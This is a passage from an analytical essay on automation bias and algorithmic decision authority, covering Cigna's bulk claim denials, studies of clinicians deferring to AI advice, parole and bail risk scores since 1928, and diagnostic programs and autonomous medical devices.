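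Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found the explanation about faster payment hard to believe because the company had been paying these claims before.

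Signing in bulk sometimes replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. Until Cigna put one nerve test on the list, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that small claims had cost more to review than to pay. Adding the test changed the default from payment to refusal, and a doctor's signature was supposed to supply the review that the law required. Appeals were a weak check because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to file one.

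By the definitions used here, these decisions were unreviewed, even though each had a doctor's name on it. Authority had moved from the doctors to the managers who wrote the list, and not in any deep sense to a machine. With a language model, it is harder to say who has the authority, because nobody writes out the model's criteria line by line.

### Experiments on automation bias

Cigna's doctors could hardly have read the files at that speed. But people also defer to machines when they have time to disagree. Researchers call this automation bias when someone relies on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alert (an error of omission) or follow its wrong advice (an error of commission). Approving the output of a system that is nearly always right is not automation bias, and Meehl's evidence would often support doing so.

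*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that experts can be misled too, but the size of the drop doesn't carry over to hospitals, because a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

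Newer studies have tested people's reliance on language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted gap was 14 points across all six cases, or about 28 points on the three altered cases if it came entirely from those.

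PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to check AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with any given error, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of them thought the drafts were safe, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

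In a hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each set of résumés. Without AI, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference. The researchers had matched the main candidates to be about equally qualified, so the résumés gave participants no reason to disagree with the AI. Using its recommendation to break a tie is reasonable if you don't know that it is biased. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle close cases, but it is weaker evidence on whether people would reject a plainly worse candidate that the AI recommended.

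Experience helped more in a study by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents recommended what to do next in 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Wrong estimates cut the junior residents' accuracy from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the senior residents' accuracy stayed at about 90%. The wrong estimates were typically 41 percentage points away from the correct ones, which may be why the senior residents recognized the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, and that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

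### Who takes the blame

Governments often try to make algorithms safe by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. He argues that the requirement also gives false reassurance, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool and for the agency and the vendor to avoid responsibility for it. He cites Detroit, where police leaders blamed poor detective work for a wrongful arrest that began with a facial-recognition match.

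Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to approve through a democratic process. Under that rule, an agency that gave its officer 300 files a day would have to show that she could find the errors in them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Such a person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because a misleading gauge made them think there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water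 level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, but newspapers blamed the accident mainly on human error. When a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

This gives institutions a reason to keep people signing even after those people have stopped deciding. It also weakens the penalties that protect human review. In the insurance example in the previous section, a large enough penalty per error kept the reviewers in place because the firm paid it. If the blame falls on the reviewer who signed, the firm can raise her caseload and avoid part of the cost. She can't respond by checking more carefully, because she has only 25 seconds per case. She will also probably have more explaining to do if she wrongly overrides the system than if she wrongly follows it.

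### When people do not defer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that how strong it is seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In some settings people often override machines, as judges do with risk scores and hiring managers do with test results.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's. The researchers think military training may be part of the reason, though they can't prove it. Nobody's life was at stake in this survey. In combat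 in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

Pathologists were also fairly resistant to AI advice in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which they estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold only 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The 38 wrong switches are about 7% of all assessments, but in many assessments the AI gave no wrong advice, so the rate of deference to wrong advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't make wrong switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

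The cadets and the pathologists both gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. The doctors checking draft replies and the people screening résumés saw the machine's output from the start, as most reviewers at work do. Asking for an independent answer first may therefore be a good safeguard. But the reviewer then has to work through every case herself, which removes most of the time savings the institution hoped for.

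Doctors at work also use AI-drafted messages less than the simulations suggest. At a large health system in New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they were offered between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low take-up in other real-world pilots, where clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 messages that suggests a reason. The drafts were often too long or contained wrong or irrelevant details, and correcting them could take more work than they saved.

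A doctor who ignores a drafted reply to a patient writes the one she would have written anyway. At Cigna, a doctor who wanted to disagree had to open a file, and she received a monthly scorecard showing how fast she cleared cases. Authority is most likely to move unnoticed where people can agree with a click but need twenty minutes to disagree. This is true of a lot of high-volume work in insurance and benefits, but not of a doctor answering a patient she knows.

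### Telling real review from habit

An institution's override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread. A rate near zero, like the Pennsylvania parole board's, could reflect either deference or careful agreement, and a high rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who overrides 100 at random will correct about 5 errors and spoil 95 good decisions, while one who reads the files might override only 40 and correct 35 errors. A more useful measure is how often overrides fall on cases that the system got wrong. To calculate it, an institution needs to learn the true outcomes later or have someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's recommendation.

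*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a comparison of this kind from a randomised trial in real clinics. An algorithm trained to distinguish notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from notes written without it did little better than chance. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, and in that case the comparison can't show whether the doctors would have caught its mistakes.

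A very short time per case can rule out review, but a long one doesn't prove that review took place. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and a file that stays open for ten minutes may have been left open while the reviewer was away. Computer logs are more informative if they show whether a reviewer spends longer on difficult cases, as someone reading the files would.

Planting errors is the most direct test of whether reviewers are really reviewing. The institution mixes in some recommendations it knows to be wrong, counts how many the reviewers reject, and stops the others before they take effect. Dawes's test of his colleagues at Oregon worked much the same way. By this test, only a quarter to a third of the doctors in Biro's study properly reviewed a given faulty draft. A few planted errors aren't enough to judge an individual, since someone who catches 7 out of 20 could have a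 true rate from about 18% to 57%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes. If reviewers know about the test, they regain some of the incentive to read every file, which they lose when the system is accurate.

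## Parole and bail: risk scores since 1928

Illinois began giving its parole board statistical predictions within five years of Burgess's 1928 study. Most other states took at least another forty years, and nearly all of them used the predictions only as advice. Parole boards have no competitors, so they are a good test of how quickly decision authority is handed over without competitive pressure. Bail courts adopted risk scores later, but researchers have measured much more closely how judges respond to them.

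### Burgess's scores

In the mid-1920s a supervisor and three assistants decided parole for all of Illinois, which had more than 7,000 prisoners. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reports that they spent two or three minutes with each man they saw. In 1926 some prisoners murdered a deputy warden during an escape, and police searching the deputy warden's office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling paroles. The governor responded by appointing a commission of outside experts, including Ernest Burgess, according to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026).

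Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and looked for characteristics that went with violating parole. For his score he used 21 of them, such as the type of offence, work record and neighbourhood. A man got one point for each characteristic on which he belonged to a group with a below-average violation rate. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the result:

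| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Harcourt applies these rates to all 3,000 parolees, but the groups total only 1,000. Their combined violation rate is 28.5%, close to the 28.4% that Burgess reported for Joliet prison, while the other two prisons had rates of 22.1% and 26.5%. So the table almost certainly covers Joliet alone. The often-quoted extremes therefore come from a group of 68 men with one violator and a group of 25 men with 19.

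Burgess also reported how well two prison psychiatrists had predicted parole outcomes. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's summary. The psychiatrists' predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the score, but their predictions of failure were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69%. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful, and Burgess didn't make clear how many they had set aside. Meehl thought it safe to favour the score anyway. That seems reasonable for predictions of failure, where the gap is large, but we can't tell from these figures how the two methods would have compared on the same men.

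The score's two percentages match the table if one predicts failure for the 110 men with six points or fewer and success for everyone else. That rule is correct for 757 of 1,000 men, while predicting success for every man is correct for 715. The score therefore removes 42 of the 285 errors, about 15%. It would probably have done a little worse on new cases, because Burgess chose the points using the records of the men he then scored. It was much better at ranking people. Only 28 of the 405 men with the highest scores violated parole, so the ranking would be very useful to a board that wanted to release some prisoners early and could choose which.

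### Why other states waited

Illinois started using the scores in 1932 and 1933, and a 1933 law paid for sociologists and actuaries to prepare a prediction for every prisoner up for parole. By 1939 the board employed three of them. They sent their report to the board, which still decided whether to grant parole. In 1955 Schuessler knew of no other state with such a system, and Harcourt finds that only one other state used statistical prediction in parole as of 1961. Victor Evjen surveyed the states and reported in 1962 that almost none used the tables.

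Harcourt attributes the delay to scarce money, "not lack of will." He thinks officials had wanted to predict individual behaviour since the turn of the century and relied on personal judgment only because they couldn't afford anything better. This explanation fits the years before 1933 well. California had no state parole officer until 1914, and the Illinois researchers sometimes needed two or three days to put a single prisoner's file in order. The explanation fits the next thirty years less well. Burgess's commission thought that one competent statistician could compile the necessary information and improve the predictions, and it is hard to believe that nearly every state lacked the money for one statistician until the 1960s.

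Norman Hayner, a sociologist, had more direct experience. He served on Washington State's parole board from 1951 to 1956 and later wrote about the state's parole system in *Setting the Minimum Sentence in Washington State*. His 1958 article, *Why Do Parole Boards Lag in the Use of Prediction Scores?*, gave five reasons. Board members worried about public opinion, wanted to encourage prisoners to use their time well, firmly believed that every case was unique, and disliked the prediction tables. Laws and customs also limited whom they could release.

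Some of these reasons have merit. Burgess's score contained only one item about conduct in prison, the man's punishment record, so a board that released people strictly by score would have given them little reason to learn a trade or behave well. That problem would remain even if the score predicted perfectly. Public opinion is a different kind of reason because it concerns the board's own position. If a board releases a man despite a bad score and he commits a murder, the score is written evidence of the board's mistake.

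An early study at Joliet tested the belief that each case is unique. Ferris Laune, the prison's first actuary, thought that people who knew a prisoner personally might see things that his file left out. In the 1930s he asked several inmates to predict how 150 fellow prisoners would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check 110 of these predictions, and they were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method. Neither did much better than assuming that every prisoner had the average chance of success.

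Schuessler's review suggests that boards also had reason to doubt the tables. Across 22 published tables, the scores produced on average 16% fewer errors than predicting the same outcome for everyone, about the same as the Joliet figures imply. The tables also went out of date. Illinois's 1938 table overestimated how often men paroled in 1939 and 1940 would break the rules, because violation rates had fallen at every score. In a federal study, violation rates followed the scores closely among 5,683 men released over one year, but were erratic among 2,838 released in the next six months. Lloyd Ohlin devised a way to update the Illinois table every year using parolees' first twelve months after release, and found that 12 of the 21 items predicted as well as all 21.

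These are good reasons not to replace a parole board with a risk table. They don't show that the board was any better, and boards were rarely tested the same way.

Stevenson and Cox trace the scores to eugenic criminology, whose proponents blamed most crime on people with inborn defects and wanted to lock them up before they could offend or have children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society and sorted prisoners into "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. His research assistant, Clark Tibbitts, later built a score for young prisoners at Pontiac that counted being Black against them. The evidence is plain for Tibbitts's tool but more indirect for Burgess, as Stevenson and Cox acknowledge of the early writing in general. In Burgess's own data, recent immigrants violated parole less often than older immigrant groups such as the Irish and British. None of Hayner's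 five reasons concerned race, so this history probably did little to slow adoption at the time. It matters more now because many of the facts today's tools use correlate with race, even though the tools leave race itself out.

### What a federal board did with a score

Hardly any boards used the tables, so researchers began asking what kind of table would suit the boards. At a June 1971 workshop held by a research project of the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, parole board members argued that a table would get more support if it included factors that could change, especially a prisoner's progress in prison. Hayner had made a similar point about encouraging prisoners to use their time well.

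The project also tried to make a table that the United States Board of Parole would accept. The board rejected the first, a California score with seven factors, even though it worked about as well on federal prisoners as on Californian ones. Members thought seven factors were too few and objected that none reflected behaviour in prison or plans for release. The researchers then used just 315 past cases to build a table with twenty factors, including recent punishments and whether the prisoner planned to live with his wife or children. It used Burgess's method of giving one point per favourable factor, and the board approved a trial.

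The trial ran from November 1971 to June 1972. The last digit of a prisoner's identification number determined what the members received with his file. In the table below, time held means the months until release or the next review, counting immediate parole as zero. A negative correlation means that prisoners with better scores waited less.

| Added to the file | Cases | Correlation of score with time held | Average time held |
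|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 956 | −.18 | 7.3 months |
| A request to estimate the risk | 477 | −.29 | 8.5 months |
| The score | 173 | −.35 | 8.5 months |
| The score and the request | 575 | −.30 | 9.2 months |

Time held tracked the score more closely when members saw it, but asking them to write down their own estimate had nearly as large an effect. Much of the score's influence may have come from making members think about risk. The score accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in time held, up from 3% when nobody saw it.

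Members also used the score unevenly. Prisoners' average chance of success was about 70% according to the table, but about 61% in the members' estimates, whether or not they had seen the score. Members were more willing to lower an estimate after seeing a bad score than to raise it after seeing a good one. Prisoners therefore waited longer on average when the board had a score, even though the scores were more favourable than the board's own opinions. With the score, two members looking at the same case gave closer estimates of risk but disagreed about the decision just as often. This suggests that most of their disagreements were about something other than risk, such as how much punishment a crime deserved.

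### Guidelines and the end of many parole boards

Statistical prediction became common in parole in the 1970s, once boards combined it with judgments about punishment. Typical guidelines used a grid that ranked offences by seriousness on one side and grouped prisoners by risk score on the other. Each cell gave a range of months to serve. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* describes guidelines as a response to complaints that boards were arbitrary, inconsistent and inaccurate. A grid gave boards facing these complaints a way to defend their decisions, which a prediction alone had not.

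The board used the federal risk score, called the Salient Factor Score, alongside the seriousness of the offence. Harcourt lists seven factors, most of them about the prisoner's record: earlier convictions, earlier imprisonment, age at first commitment, whether the offence involved car theft or cheques, earlier parole revocations, drug history and employment. The score's designers chose Burgess's method of adding up points because staff could apply it easily.

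From 1976, federal law let the Parole Commission, the board's successor, depart from its guidelines for good cause if it gave the prisoner specific reasons in writing. This was close to default use. But the officials who applied the grid also controlled it, so they decided how much the formula's prediction counted. They could make every range longer or shorter without changing the score, and they chose the release date within each range.

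Personal judgment remained common elsewhere. Wenk wrote in *The Diagnostic Parole Prediction Index* (1979) that correctional staff still relied on it more often than on tables. By then, many states had started to abolish parole release. Maine did so in 1975, and Illinois, which had used scores longest, followed in the late 1970s. Congress abolished parole for future federal offenders in 1984. By 1996, according to figures Harcourt cites, more than ten jurisdictions had eliminated parole release, another 25 had parole guidelines, and 15 had sentencing guidelines.

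Parole boards that had resisted a formula for decades lost their authority within a few years. Legislatures and sentencing commissions replaced them with fixed rules about how long each kind of offender should serve, and seldom with a prediction formula. The rules were applied mechanically, but the people who wrote them were choosing penalties, not just fitting past outcomes. Officials were able to protect their discretion while the argument was about accuracy, but not once voters and legislators turned against discretion itself.

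Risk scores kept spreading among the boards that survived. Harcourt's later book, *Against Prediction*, counts 28 states that used them in parole decisions in 2004. If the threshold for adoption is half the states, reaching it took at most 76 years from Burgess's study. It might have taken only 50 if every state that adopted guidelines in the 1970s is counted, but many guidelines contained no tested prediction. *The Future of Parole in America* (2017) reports "pronounced growth" in boards' reliance on risk tools. It also finds that policies meant to favour release at the first opportunity are often only advisory, and that boards too often depart from them because they think a prisoner hasn't served enough time.

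### What judges do with risk scores

After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant until trial and on what conditions. In most places the main question is whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime, which suits a formula better than parole does. Using hundreds of thousands of New York City cases, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that judges who followed their algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, the judges could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime.

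These estimates come from simulations, and no one knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. To address this, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. They also checked whether judges might be pursuing other aims, but no one can rule that out completely. The estimates are best read as the gain available if judges cared only about the measured outcomes and followed the algorithm's recommendations.

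A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and presumed release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the presumption if they gave a reason. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that following the presumption would have meant immediate release without money bail for about 90% of defendants, but judges granted this to only about 29%. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but it raised the release rate only slightly, and over the following years they drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose a little. A legal default can therefore still work like advice if judges can override it with a brief explanation.

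Virginia gave judges a risk score to use when sentencing people convicted of non-violent crimes. It was designed to identify the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound offenders so that judges could consider other punishments for them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. But there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young people, who got high scores because they are the most likely to reoffend. The judges probably considered young people less to blame, which could reasonably justify the leniency even if it looks like a mistake when judges are assessed only on predicting crime.

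Overrides can also be careless. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, distinguishes judges who override well from those who don't. When they departed from the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of facts it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. Grove and Meehl had known of no study that distinguished good overrides from careless ones, and this one partly fills that gap. It supports letting a few judges override freely, though a court would first have to identify them and then explain to the others why they couldn't do the same.

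The best test of whether showing a judge the score changes anything comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose which cases came with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the first 1,891 cases the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a further analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following its recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge.

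That last result goes against the pattern in Meehl's comparisons and the New York simulation. It comes from one county and a deliberately simple score, whereas the New York algorithm used far more detailed methods. The score's recommendations also depend on a threshold that somebody chose, and a poor threshold can produce bad recommendations from good predictions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that any formula will beat any judge.

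### Where a score settles the case

Stevenson and Cox report that more than 1,000 American counties, about a third of the total, use risk scores for bail, and at least 27 states use them in sentencing. Nearly all of this use is advisory. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *Loomis* that a judge may consider a score but may not let it determine the sentence.

One exception is Kentucky, which in 2017 began letting pretrial officers release many people charged with minor, non-violent offences on the basis of their risk scores, without asking a judge. An officer still has to calculate the score and check that the charge qualifies, but the score is closer to an unreviewed decision than to the advice that Kentucky's judges had been ignoring.

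Since August 2024, Louisiana prisoners who remain eligible for parole under the older rules can get a hearing only if a program called TIGER rates them as low risk. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the program relies on facts a prisoner can't change, such as his work history before prison and his age at first arrest, and ignores what he has done to reform. One man it ruled out was 70 and nearly blind. The parole board can't override the rating, because these cases never reach the board. Experts told ProPublica that no other state used a score to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners.

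The two exceptions carry different risks. Kentucky will find out if its score is too lenient, because people will miss court or commit new crimes, but nobody will find out if Louisiana's is too strict, because the men it wrongly excludes stay in prison. Louisiana had built TIGER to help match prisoners with rehabilitation programmes, then made it a test for parole eligibility in a single legislative session. In the same session, the state abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime after that August.

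## Medicine: diagnostic programs since the 1970s

Since the early 1970s, doctors have had programs that could match or beat them at particular diagnoses, and nearly all of these programs have only given advice. In that time, regulators have also let a few machines diagnose or treat people with no doctor present. An airport defibrillator detects whether someone's heart needs a shock, and an insulin pump adjusts its wearer's dose during sleep. This difference has little to do with accuracy and more to do with whether a doctor was already doing the job.

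### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at Leeds General Infirmary tested a program on patients with sudden abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem and the records of earlier patients to work out how likely each of seven diagnoses was. In the test, 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had pain with no serious cause, so the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain were 28 to 49 before any questions. If pain moved to the lower right side in 60% of appendicitis cases and 10% of harmless ones (invented figures), a patient with that symptom would have odds of 28 × 0.6 to 49 × 0.1, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour of appendicitis. The program repeated this calculation for each further symptom.

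The program's top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of the 304 patients. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%, even though he often saw the patient hours after a more junior surgeon had collected the program's data, by which time the signs were clearer. Following the program would have led to six unnecessary operations, whereas the surgeons performed more than twenty. The surgeons also delayed surgery by over eight hours for six patients with appendicitis.

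The doctors improved during the study. By the time it covered 552 patients, the share of appendices that burst before surgery had fallen from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended in August 1972, the share gradually rose back towards its old level.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger trial, with 16,737 patients in eight British hospitals. After the hospitals began using the program, the diagnostic accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

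More than half of the improvement came from a structured form for recording the patient's symptoms, rather than from the computer. In four of the hospitals, some doctors used only the form, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8%. The form probably helped because it made junior doctors ask the right questions.

The program itself was right in 68.2% of cases, excluding those that doctors thought too obvious to enter, far below the 91.8% at Leeds. Adams and colleagues point out that more experienced doctors took part in the original study, and a program that relies on a doctor's examination can't be much better than the examination.

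The system appeared to save more than it cost, though none of the savings went to the junior doctor who did the typing. The equipment cost £2,500 per hospital plus £500 a year, and some hospitals also paid an assistant about £3,000 a year. If all eight had done so, the total cost over two years would have been about £76,000. Adams and colleagues put the direct savings at £210,000, but they warned that freed beds and staff can stand idle, in which case budgets do not shrink.

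The National Health Service (NHS) never made the program routine. Lack of time was probably a bigger obstacle than hostility to computers. About 30% of the users who answered a survey complained that the system was slow to use when they were busy, but 94% wanted it more widely available and only four disapproved of it on principle. Even when the researchers encouraged doctors to consult the computer, the doctors did so themselves in only 44.5% of cases, and a research assistant did it for them in another 29.6%. Ultrasound and CT scans later gave surgeons a more direct way to find an inflamed appendix.

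### MYCIN and the chest-pain rule

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules that its builders wrote with specialists, so it was mechanical but not actuarial. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight outside experts to judge treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed each one. The experts found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65% of their ratings, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

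Eight experts rated each prescriber on ten patients, and MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings out of 80, against 50 for the best faculty member. On this very small set of cases, the program was about as good as a top specialist and clearly better than a weak one. No hospital ever used it for routine care. A doctor had to answer dozens of questions at a terminal, often for half an hour, typing in facts already in the paper chart. Nobody had settled who would be liable for its mistakes, either.

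The cardiologist Lee Goldman developed a rule for chest pain that took far less time to use. It estimated whether a patient was having a heart attack from an electrocardiogram and answers to a few questions. In 1988 his team reported a test on 4,770 emergency patients. The rule and the doctors both caught 88% of the heart attacks, but the rule correctly cleared 74% of the other patients, compared with 71% for the doctors. Following the rule would have cut needless admissions to intensive care by 11.5%.

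That gain is modest, and doctors had a reason to forgo it. A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack may be sued, while admitting a healthy patient only adds to the hospital's costs. When Thomas Lee, Goldman and others later gave hospital doctors risk estimates for their own chest-pain patients, the doctors kept admitting patients much as before.

Cook County Hospital, a public hospital in Chicago, got a different result with a later version of Goldman's rule, in a study that Brendan Reilly and colleagues published in 2002. The rule was much the same in both places, but Cook County was short of monitored beds and had made the rule part of its admission process. The share of patients without serious complications who went to less intensive beds rose from 21% to 36%. Patients who did develop complications were as likely as before to be in a monitored bed.

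### Mammography software and a sepsis alarm

American radiologists took up a much less useful tool within a decade. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can look again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in 2002. In a large group of American screening centres, the share of mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

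In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that clinics that adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) sent about a fifth more women for biopsies, without clearly finding more cancers. In a 2015 study, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 625,000 mammograms read with or without CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. By then the software was costing American patients and insurers over $400 million a year. Lehman's team could not randomise the women, but they would probably have seen a large benefit if there had been one.

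Epic sells the records system that many American hospitals use. Its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, spread because those hospitals could switch it on without buying anything new or asking staff to enter more data. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Random alarms at that rate would have caught 18% of the cases rather than 33%, so the model had some value, but about 88 of every 100 patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

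Nurses and doctors who learned to ignore those alarms were mostly right. The junior doctors who skipped the abdominal-pain program had less reason to, as did those who saw a patient's chest-pain risk and admitted her anyway. How widely a medical tool is used is therefore poor evidence of how good it is. Hospitals widely adopted the two weaker tools because one brought in money and the other took almost no effort.

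### Devices that diagnose or treat on their own

An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the heart's rhythm. If it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, it charges, and a recorded voice tells the bystander to press a button. Otherwise, the button does nothing. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves. The bystander could refuse to press the button, but someone who can't read a heart rhythm has no grounds to disagree. Douglas Weaver and colleagues reported in 1988 that 30% of patients with a shockable rhythm survived when Seattle firefighters used AEDs before paramedics arrived, compared with 19% when firefighters gave only CPR.

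A closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjusts the flow of insulin up to 288 times a day. The wearer still has to tell most pumps about meals, and a doctor chooses some of the settings. The FDA approved the first such pump, Medtronic's 670G, after a three-month study of 124 people with no control group. A 2019 randomised trial of a rival system in 168 people provided stronger evidence. The share of time that users' glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group's stayed at 59%.

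IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, comes closest to replacing a doctor's judgment. A nurse or assistant photographs the retina, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends retesting in a year. In a trial at ten primary-care sites, it caught 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and cleared 91% of those who didn't. The FDA allowed its sale in April 2018 without requiring a specialist to review the images.

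| Device | Main evidence | US approval | Who pays | Use | Without the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED | 1988 | 1980s; home sale without prescription from 2004 | Building owners, airlines, emergency services | Common in public places | Chest compressions until paramedics arrive |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | 2016, 2019 | 2016 | US insurers; the NHS in England since 2024 | Hundreds of thousands of people | The patient or a parent adjusts the dose |
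| Diabetic eye test | 2018 | 2018 | US insurers, through a billing code created in 2021 | About 15,000 US claims by mid-2023 | Referral to a specialist, which many patients skip |

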